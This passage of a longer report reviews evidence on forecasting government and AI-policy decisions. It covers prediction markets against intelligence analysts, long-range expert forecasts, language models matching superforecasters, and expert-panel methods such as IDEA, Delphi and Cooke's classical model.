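Analysts usually write their forecasts in words, so making them trade or give numbers may put them at a disadvantage. In another study, researchers tried to avoid this by testing the agencies' written reports against the ICPM. They took 41 reports from 2012 to 2014, each the agreed view of leading analysts from several agencies, and turned their forecasts into 99 questions. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports estimated the probabilities they implied. The ICPM's traders forecast the same questions.

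The market was off by 30 percentage points on average, and the reports by 42. The traders had more recent news, because the questions opened at least 13 days after a report came out. But when the readers adjusted their estimates for current events, the reports' average error fell only to 39 points. The market's lead was also smaller when more time had passed between the report and the question, though one would expect it to be larger if more recent news explained it.

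Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Of the 15 events to which the market gave a probability of around 70%, 4 happened, as did 8 of the 24 to which the reports gave that probability.

The reports' score may reflect the readers as much as the authors. Readers' estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. The psychologist David Mandel later noted that readers whose own forecasts were accurate also tended to infer accurate forecasts from the reports. With only five readers, this is a serious weakness, and it is also a practical reason to put numbers in reports.

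The reports were still useful. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecasts away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and 32 of those changes improved accuracy. The readers had apparently learned something from the analysis that the report's forecast did not reflect. An official could sensibly use a crowd's forecast for the probability and still read an analyst's report for the explanation.

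### How a market arrives at a probability

If a contract pays 100 cents when an event happens, a trader who thinks the event is 60% likely will buy at 50 cents and stop buying when the price reaches 60. The price therefore settles where the amount traders want to buy equals the amount others want to sell.

Small markets may have nobody willing to take the other side of a trade. Many solve this with an automated trader that always quotes a price and raises or lowers it after each purchase. Under the most common formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, pushing the price of an event down from p to q costs:

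b × ln(p ÷ q)

The organizer sets the parameter b, which determines how much money it takes to move prices. Because the cost depends on the ratio of the old price to the new one, moving an event from 10% to 2% costs as much as moving it from 50% to 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the first trade returns a profit of about 5% and the second about 37%. A trader with little cash can earn more elsewhere than by correcting a price of 10% that should be 2%, so small probabilities can stay too high.

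Strijbis and colleagues ran a market of this type in 2023 and 2024. They gave each participant €10 for each of three rounds and let them keep what they had at the end. Between 281 and 334 people, many of them students, traded in each round, and the market covered 55 events in all. The Brier score was between 0.04 and 0.06 for most of each round. That's low, but most of the questions were about unlikely disasters, where low scores are easy to get. Traders also overestimated the probability of events by about 10%, as expected from the cost formula.

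The researchers compared their market with Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, two platforms that poll forecasters and give more weight to people with good records. The market's Brier score was 0.046, compared with 0.073 for the polls. The researchers cautiously interpreted this as evidence that a well-designed market can be at least as accurate as a poll.

Even that reading depends heavily on one election. The researchers published 24 paired forecasts, and about two-thirds of the market's advantage comes from Argentina's presidential runoff in November 2023. The runoff counts twice because each candidate has a separate entry. Traders gave the winner, Javier Milei, a 45% chance, compared with 23% in the poll.

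Ten of the 24 pairs concern elections, and the data for one more, on the US debt ceiling, contradict the article's text. On the other 13, which cover wars, riots, leaders losing power and a TikTok ban, the polls scored slightly better than the market (0.014 versus 0.017). None of the 13 events happened, so a no-change forecast would have scored a perfect zero. The study is good evidence that a few hundred amateurs with €10 each can produce sensible prices, but it can't show whether markets or polls are better at forecasting what governments do.

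### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

A no-change forecast at the start of 2022 would have missed Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February. On 1 January, The Economist reported that prediction markets put the chance of an invasion that year at 43%. Many Western observers would have thought that too high, according to Strijbis and colleagues.

The 43% forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine has a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.81, and a forecast of zero would have scored 1. Wars between states are so rare that a base rate alone would have given a very low probability. Traders could take account of the Russian troops gathering on the border, which a model trained on yearly data would have missed. A 43% chance of invasion gave a company with staff in Kyiv good reason to plan an evacuation.

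A market could also get this question right by overestimating the risk of war everywhere, so the next table shows forecasts of dramatic events that didn't happen, taken from the 2023 market and the polling platforms.

| Event | Date of forecast | Market | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine announce a ceasefire | 31 January 2023 | 12% | 11% |
| Russia detonates a nuclear device in Ukraine | 31 January 2023 | 16% | 10% |
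| Putin stops being president | 31 January 2023 | 12% | 20% |
| Ceasefire or peace agreement | 15 September 2023 | 7% | 3% |
| Russia uses nuclear weapons against Ukraine | 15 September 2023 | 4% | 1% |
| Putin stops being president | 15 September 2023 | 9% | 5% |

None of these events happened by its deadline. The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because some of the deadlines differed and the 1% forecast also depended on an American delivery of fighter aircraft. The 16% for a nuclear detonation looks too high beside the poll's 10%, especially since the poll's question ran two months longer.

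Still, the outcomes don't show that the traders were wrong. If all six probabilities were correct and the events were independent, there was a 53% chance that none would happen. Including the invasion, only one of seven war-related events happened, and seven forecasts are too few to judge how well calibrated markets are on war.

### Should people bet on war?

On 19 November 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would stop federally regulated markets from offering contracts like these. Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026) reports that it passed by voice vote, after senators unanimously agreed to take it out of committee. The bill covers contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations and a person's death. It still needs House approval and the president's signature, and no House vote had been reported by early December.

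*Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the cases that worried politicians. Shortly before US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, one trader bet that he would lose power and made more than $400,000. Bets by someone who knows about a planned raid make the price a better forecast, but they may also warn the target. Polymarket's chief executive has defended conflict markets as a source of useful information, and the 43% for Ukraine gives him some support, but that benefit is hard to weigh against the risk to soldiers on a secret operation.

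Reading a market's price as a probability can also mislead. The exchange Kalshi offered a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. After Khamenei was killed, Kalshi declined to pay the people who had bet that he would go. Its rules excluded death, so the price had never measured the chance that Iran would have a new leader.

If the bill becomes law, American exchanges probably couldn't list a contract on a US strike against a foreign data center. They could still offer contracts on AI legislation or executive orders. Forecasts of war would continue on platforms such as Metaculus, which only collect probabilities and don't list contracts.

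### Questions that took 25 years to answer

Most tournament questions close within a year or so. While working on *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also collected some much longer-range forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters the same question and added one about which countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if the subject was central to their professional work.

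| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| No-change forecast | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders:** experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| No-change forecast | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Experts were clearly better over every time range than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They gave countries that did so within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts, and they raised fewer false alarms. Expertise made no difference to accuracy on borders. Both groups beat the no-change forecast on both subjects over 10 and 25 years, although they spent only about a minute on each country.

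This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is thin. The nuclear result rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write zero, and 65% of answers were zeros.

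Nuclear experts may have had an advantage because they had useful knowledge to draw on. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. A state-run AI project may also give early signs, such as budgets, buildings and recruitment. But nuclear experts in 1997 could learn from half a century of weapons programs, and AI experts have no such history to study.

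The forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Someone who thinks there's a 2% chance each year that a government will take over a leading AI company should put the chance over 25 years at about 40%, if nothing else changes.

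Tetlock and colleagues also checked how much the ranking depended on luck. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack took place, so the experts scored better. If one had occurred by 2007, the experts' average score on the nuclear-war questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73 (lower is better). Because one event would have reversed the ranking, accuracy over a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes.

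### Language models as forecasters

Forecasts can now come from AI models as well as people. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that in October 2025 superforecasters still led the best language models by a modest margin on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting. By July 2026, several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

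Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models were competing with a snapshot of human performance. That's a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but Metaculus has since tested bots against people on current questions, with similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the score for a team of the best bots against a team of professional forecasters. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won.

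| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The humans' summer lead was far too small to distinguish from chance. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about six points either way, which is consistent with a modest advantage for either side but not with a gap as large as the one in 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten. The team result also depended on which bots were included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

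AI systems have also done well in open competition. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held first place and four more of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions.

These competitions mix politics with other subjects, so a tie overall needn't mean a tie on what governments will do. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, for instance, generates some of its questions from databases of armed conflict and others from economic and stock market data. Other ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current market price when they answer them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 and found that none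 had clearly beaten that price, though an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came close. A model could therefore score almost as well as a superforecaster on these questions by copying the market, but copying wouldn't help with an AI policy question that nobody is trading.

Tests on past events have a different problem: the outcome may be in a model's training data or turn up in its searches. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this by testing models on the war that began in the Middle East in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments in its first week or so, gave the models only the news published up to each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models' reasoning about incentives and military constraints was often good, and some predicted escalation before the fighting started.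 They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many governments. Early on they also predicted that the war would be contained quickly, but their predictions changed as it spread.

Li and colleagues set out to study how models reason, not to rank them as forecasters, and companies have released stronger models since March. But the weakness they found matters for AI policy, where the outcome often depends on what several governments and companies signal to one another. Bosse and colleagues' machine-written questions, many about government policy, are closer to what an AI policy forecaster needs. The best system did well on the set as a whole.

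The practical appeal of AI forecasting systems is that they are faster and cheaper than human teams. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, and judges that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. An analyst can ask a model dozens of narrow AI policy questions in an afternoon and ask again whenever the news changes.

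Researchers still need to find out how far that accuracy extends to other kinds of question. The first kind Alexander lists is conditional forecasts, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many questions about AI policy take this form, and they are slow to score because the condition often isn't met.

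## Running a panel of experts

Tournaments and prediction markets need many participants and a steady supply of questions that close. A ministry with one unusual question and a month to answer it can ask a dozen specialists instead. If the specialists talk until they agree, the most senior or most confident person may decide the answer. Structured expert judgment reduces that risk by recording what each expert thinks before the group can influence them.

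### From recruitment to a final number

Suppose the ministry wants to know how likely the US Department of Commerce is to issue a binding order against the release of a new AI model before 2028. The organizers first list the knowledge the question calls for, such as trade law, White House politics and what the next models will be able to do. They then recruit experts in each area, including some from the companies that would have to obey the order. The panel can be small. Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* lists 49 studies with panels of 4 to 48 experts.

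The organizers then brief the experts on the purpose, the format of the answers and how they will be scored. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) strongly recommends a dry run with one or two specialists, mainly to find ambiguous wording. Those specialists should not serve on the panel, since they have seen the questions. Practice questions also help, because many experts have never had to put numbers on their uncertainty.

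Each panelist then makes a private estimate. Under the IDEA protocol, panelists give the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then their best estimate. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that asking for the bounds first keeps people from anchoring on their best estimate. The bounds also make panelists think about reasons for both a higher and a lower number, though they have no precise statistical meaning for a one-off event.

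Suppose five panelists answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. A facilitator shows everyone the answers and reasons, without names, and opens a discussion. It emerges that the panelist at 60% had counted a company's voluntary delay as an order, and that another panelist knows of a legal power the rest had overlooked. All five then answer again in private, with 8%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The average has fallen from 21% to 17%, but the median has risen from 10% to 15%, because the discussion corrected errors in both directions.

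The organizers combine the second estimates using a rule they chose beforehand, here a simple average. They should report the range of 8% to 30% along with the 17% average, so the ministry can see how much the experts still disagree.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

The example follows IDEA, the procedure Anderson-Samways and Delaney used for their workshop on a US government AI project. IDEA adapts the Delphi method, in which panelists answer questionnaires over several rounds and never talk to one another. Between rounds, the facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers. Delphi's designers wanted the panel to reach a consensus, but many organizers no longer insist on one.

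The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the third procedure, the classical model. Experts usually answer each question once, often in separate interviews, and the organizers weight their answers by how well they did on test questions.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between panelists | Written feedback only | Open discussion between rounds | Little beyond a shared briefing |
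| Estimates per question | Two or more | Two | Usually one |
| Combining the answers | Consensus or a summary such as the median | Any stated rule, often an average | Weights based on test questions |
| Best suited to | People who can't speak freely in front of others | Yes-or-no questions whose wording needs debate | Quantities, when good test questions exist |

Delphi makes sense for a panel of serving officials, who may not want to contradict a superior in a meeting. However, misunderstandings can persist through every round. Hanea and colleagues mention an attempt to collect probability distributions by Delphi that ran into long delays, possibly because the experts could not ask anyone what the questions meant.

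IDEA is the natural choice for the Commerce Department question because the answer depends on what counts as an order. Panelists may give away their first estimates during the discussion, so their second estimates need to be anonymous.

Cooke's model would suit a question such as how much a government will spend on its own AI program in 2030. It requires more preparation and an analyst who is comfortable with statistics. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) consider finding such an analyst the hardest part. Organizers can also combine the methods by running an IDEA panel and then applying Cooke's weights to the second estimates.

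### How Cooke's weights work

The organizers know, or will soon learn, the answers to the test questions, called seed questions, but the experts don't know them. Experts answer both these and the real questions by giving three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

If an expert's ranges are accurate, about 1 of every 20 true answers should fall below the 5% point, 9 between the 5% and 50% points, 9 between the 50% and 95% points, and 1 above the 95% point. The table compares those numbers with the results of two hypothetical experts.

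| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Above the 95% point | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Expert A is overconfident. Eight of the 20 answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. Cooke measures the mismatch with this formula:

test statistic = 2N × sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

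N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each interval, and p is the share that should have. For expert A:

40 × (0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05)) ≈ 12.45

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would get a statistic at least this high by chance. The analyst looks it up in a standard table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert A scores about 0.006. Expert B's statistic is only 1.78, which gives a score of 0.62.

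An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range that covers every expert's answers, usually with 10% added at each end. The information score is:

information = sum of p × ln(p ÷ r)

Here r is the share of the overall range that each of the expert's four intervals covers. Suppose the overall range is 0 to 100. If expert A answers 10, 20 and 30, the four intervals cover 10%, 10%, 10% and 70% of it, and the score is 1.19. If expert B answers 10, 30 and 60, the score is 0.41. The analyst averages these scores over all the seed questions.

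An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If the two experts' average information scores are also 1.19 and 0.41, A's weight is 0.006 × 1.19, or about 0.007, and B's is 0.62 × 0.41, or about 0.25. Without a cutoff, A would have about 3% of the total weight, because B's calibration score is about 100 times as high as A's, which far outweighs A's almost threefold advantage in information.

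With the cutoff in place, experts can maximize their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't specify the cutoff's level, so the analyst tries different levels and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves several experts with no weight, including some who did well. Hanea and Nane point out that those experts still help to set the overall range, and that their knowledge often overlaps with that of the remaining experts.

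Small differences in calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts who gave the same ranges on ten seed questions. One expert's middle estimates were exactly right on four of the questions, but that expert scored 0.39 while the other scored 0.83. The formula counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the 50% point, so the better guesses made that expert's results look lopsided.

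### Seed questions about governments

Hanea and Nane advise using at least 15 seed questions, up from the eight to ten in Cooke's original guidance. The best ones concern the panel's own subject and have answers that come out soon after the panel meets. Past events in a related field are the last resort. For a panel on AI policy, the questions could look like this:

| Subject | Answer comes out soon | Answer already on record |
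|---|---|---|
| AI policy | How many documents mentioning AI will US agencies publish in the Federal Register next month? | How many public comments did the Commerce Department receive on a particular AI rule? |
| Related policy | How many executive orders will the president sign next month? | How many days did a particular drone rule take to go from proposal to final text? |

If a question's answer is already on record, panelists can look it up, so a facilitator should be present, at least by video, when they respond. Any background reading the organizers hand out must also omit these answers.

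Choosing seed questions that are relevant to the real ones is harder. An expert may know how many documents agencies publish in a month but have no idea whether the president would block a model. Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. That is plausible for similar tasks, but Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges tended to be worse at judging how one quantity depends on another. Organizers should therefore include seed questions about decisions that were in doubt at the time, such as how many months a government took to approve or abandon a disputed rule.

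Cooke's model also handles yes-or-no questions poorly. A version for them exists, but Hanea and Nane say people have rarely used it and it needs many more seed questions. An organizer can sometimes turn the question into a quantity by asking how many months will pass before the first order. Suppose an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% points are 8, 60 and 300 months, and the deadline is 13 months away. The model spreads the 45% probability between the first two points evenly over months 8 to 60, so the chance of an order by the deadline is 5% + 45% × 5/52, or about 9%. This doesn't work for an expert who thinks there is a 30% chance that the order will never come, because that expert has no 95% point. The panel would need a separate question on whether the order will ever come.

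### Evidence that the procedures help

Experts need some kind of check. In the 49 studies on Cooke's list, only 140 of 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests.

Many of these panels dealt with matters that will take decades to settle, so researchers mostly test the weights by cross-validation. Cooke and colleagues set the weights with about 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. They compared the results with those from weighting every expert equally. The performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies, and their score, calibration times information, was 1.63 times as high on average.

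The whole advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges, since its forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Both scores are good, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But an official who mainly wants a range that is safe to plan around could reasonably choose equal weights. The benefit of performance weighting also depended on having at least one very well-calibrated expert. In studies whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, the ratio was 2.1, compared with 1.2 in the others.

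The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using only 13 of the questions, seven experts had all the weight with some sets of 13 and none with others. A ministry should check whether its forecast comes from one person, and whether dropping a few seed questions would shift the weight to someone else.

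Critics of performance weights argue that differences between experts may be luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which is strong evidence that some experts are better calibrated than others. The researchers estimate that the differences could still be luck in about a fifth of the panels.

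A simpler improvement is to combine the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their middle estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, pulled up by a few high guesses, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across the studies, averaging the middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, which requires no seed questions. The comparison also favored the performance weights, because the researchers tested them on the same questions they had used to set them.

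Averaging the ends of the ranges is a worse mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining the distributions keeps the probability near the two original ranges and shows that the experts disagree.

Cooke created the method he is testing, though he has put the data online for others to check. For a forecaster of government action, the studies' subject matter is a bigger limitation. Of the 49 studies, one is labeled geopolitics, one is labeled political violence, one concerns terrorism and one concerns food prices after Brexit. Most of the rest cover health, natural hazards and engineering, where experts often see many similar cases and so have far more chances to learn from their mistakes than a specialist in AI policy does.

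The main test of IDEA concerned politics. Hanea and colleagues ran groups of about ten people in the ACE tournament, the US intelligence competition that the Good Judgment Project won. In all, 150 participants, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, answered at least some of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013.

Most participants' average Brier scores improved after discussion. However, no control group answered twice without discussion, so some or all of the improvement could have come from reconsidering the questions. People who posted more comments and shared more sources were more accurate, but that may be because they were more motivated. The Good Judgment Project's controlled experiments with teams are better evidence that discussion helps.

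Hanea and colleagues tested Cooke's weights on one group in one year. The weights improved the group's score slightly, but the gain wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers calculated the weights from the same questions they used to score the group. The result is therefore weak evidence for performance weighting in politics. The researchers also found no reliable link between how narrow participants' ranges were and how accurate their forecasts were, so a facilitator shouldn't give a forecast extra weight because its range is narrow.

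The evidence on Delphi is more mixed. Hanea and colleagues conclude from earlier research that accuracy can improve over successive rounds but often doesn't, even when the estimates converge. Panelists who see only the group's average may move toward it without learning anything. Feedback that includes the reasons for each estimate seems to work better, so organizers should ask panelists to explain theirs.

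### LEAP and the wrong kind of percentage

The largest expert panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers LEAP's first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts, of whom 119 worked on AI policy and the rest in computer science, economics or the AI industry. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

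LEAP resembles the first round of an IDEA panel on a much larger scale. Every month, experts privately answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. LEAP has no discussion round, but panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's, and the institute plans to repeat questions from the second year onward. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes per question. Most of the early questions were about technology and its effects, but later ones have covered government action, including restrictions on releasing AI models.

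The first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that "rapid" would best describe AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" at the end of 2030. It used this format because no outside source can settle which word fits best, whereas it can score forecasts against the result of a vote.

Nobody can recover experts' probabilities from their predictions of a vote share, because the two can be very different. One panelist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "slow", and so answer 23% while believing that "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. Another might see a 23% chance of a boom so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. That panelist could also answer 23%, the average of the possible results, or zero, the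 most likely one.

Critics pointed out the error, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The mistake is easy to repeat with political questions that have no clear test, such as whether a government has "effectively" taken control of an AI company. Organizers who want to settle such a question by vote should ask for the probability that more than half the panel will say yes.

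### What a European panel wanted and expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of experts on European AI policy. The survey used a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method meant to bring out disagreements instead of producing a consensus. Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 took part in both.

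Panelists rated statements about the future on two five-point scales, from very unlikely to very likely and from very undesirable to very desirable. The table shows four of the results.

| Statement | Rated it unlikely | Rated it desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 0% | 0% |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years | 46% | 48% |
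| Strong global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 37% | 86% |
| The EU's approach to regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies away | 46% | 5% |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the policies experts most wanted were among those they thought least likely, with global governance and citizen participation as the main examples. The gap is clear for global governance, which 86% wanted and only 28% thought likely. But the ranking doesn't fit the conclusion neatly, because more panelists thought severe restrictions on large models unlikely, although fewer wanted them. The panel was also so small that the difference between 37% and 46% is only two people.

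The answers can't be scored as forecasts, because the panelists gave no probabilities and the statements had no resolution criteria. The researchers also gave the panel only general findings from the first round and didn't ask anyone to revise an answer. These choices made sense because the researchers wanted a wide range of policy ideas and let new people join in the second round, but they mean the study can't show whether Delphi feedback improves forecasts about AI policy.

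### Wishful answers, shared background and anchoring

Experts on AI policy often have a stake in the outcome. Someone who has spent years working for a treaty may overrate its chances, and a campaigner may exaggerate a danger to get officials to act. Asking panelists separately what they want and what they expect, as Ojanen and colleagues did, lets them express their hopes outside their forecasts. The panelists' low expectations for global governance suggest that they weren't simply predicting what they wanted. Their views on innovation are harder to interpret, because few wanted EU regulation to drive companies away and few expected it to. They could be right, but only two of the 22 came from industry, so few were likely to argue the other side.

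Shared background is a problem even when everyone is honest, because people who read the same reports and talk to the same officials tend to make the same mistakes. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is c, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by:

c + (1 − c) ÷ n

With 12 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of the average forecast is 0.54 times that of a single expert, about what two independent experts would achieve. Adding 100 more people from the same circle would barely help, because the ratio can't fall below 0.5. An organizer would do better to recruit a few people who learn about the government in other ways, such as a former trade official or a lawyer who has challenged its orders in court.

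LEAP's organizers checked for some of these problems. They found that 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of those invited, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. Only 8% of respondents worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to match the invitation list made no meaningful difference to the overall results. But reweighting can't correct for differences that the organizers didn't record. If the lab employees who declined expected less regulation than those who answered, giving more weight to those who answered wouldn't make up for the missing views.

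Anchoring happens when a number in the question pulls answers toward it. LEAP told its experts that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A later version of the source put the starting figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The forecast is nine times the figure the experts saw and about four times the revised one, but we don't know what they would have forecast if they had seen 4.1%.

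The format of the answer can matter even more. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Questions about very unlikely government actions, such as an attack on a foreign AI lab, could be just as sensitive to format.

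Base rates are among the most useful things a panel can have, so leaving out all background numbers would be a mistake. A sensible compromise is to provide base rates from the start, using several reference classes so that no single number dominates, and to hold back other people's forecasts until the panelists have recorded their own. If the ministry's briefing opened with the 20% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to a US takeover of an AI company, the organizers couldn't tell whether a panel average near 20% was independent support for that forecast or a result of having seen it. With enough panelists, the organizers can measure such effects by randomly giving half the panel a different starting figure or answer format and comparing the results.

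## When judgment beats a model, and how to combine them

An analyst may have both a panel's average and a model's output for the same question, and the two will often disagree. Each method's track record doesn't show which to trust, because researchers mostly compared the conflict models with other models and simple benchmarks, and Green compared role-players with other people. Studies in which people and formal models answered the same questions provide better evidence.

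### The case for calculation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies that compared professional judgment with statistical formulas on tasks such as diagnosing patients and deciding who should get parole. He counted only studies that gave both sides the same information and tested the formula on cases that had not been used to build it. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that the formulas almost always matched or beat the professionals.

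Later reviews also found that formulas predicted better than people, though by a small margin. One review of psychology, medicine, forensics and finance put the advantage at about an eighth of a standard deviation. The usual explanation is that a formula gives a fact the same weight every time, while people neglect base rates, react to irrelevant details and feel pressure from their organizations. Several researchers therefore proposed having people choose the predictors and a formula combine them.

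### Why politics could be an exception

Mellers and colleagues, who include two leaders of the Good Judgment Project, argue that algorithms are poorly suited to geopolitics. A psychiatrist can draw on the records of thousands of patients, including blood tests, brain scans and work histories. An analyst forecasting the effects of the Syrian civil war has a single case to study, and other civil wars are fewer and more varied than patients with the same diagnosis.

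The rules can also change from one case to the next. Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine have a precedent in the Cuban missile crisis, but the circumstances of 1962 were very different. Much of the useful information is in speeches, news reports and private conversations, which are hard to turn into numbers. Outcomes can also be hard to record. In 2023 analysts still disagreed about whether uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as an end to the fighting.

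These are good reasons to expect statistical models to struggle, but they don't show that people will do well. Someone reasoning from one or two precedents has as little evidence as a model. If people did forecast better, that wouldn't contradict Meehl, because he required both sides to have the same information. In politics, a model that uses one column of monthly figures may be competing with people who read the news every day. They could forecast better because they know more, even if they reason less well.

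### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the agency behind the ACE tournament, set up the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether models could improve a crowd's forecasts. The rules barred research teams from choosing or tuning a model by hand for a particular question. Their systems had to find the data and produce a forecast automatically, sometimes with only a few hours' notice.

Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, compared their model with two groups of people in the first trial. One group was volunteers, and the other was workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The model worked by extending a series of past figures, so it could answer only 49 of the 156 questions. On those 49, volunteers who saw nothing but the question had an average Brier score of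 0.28, while the model and the equivalent group of workers both scored 0.39. (These scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, so a constant 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.)

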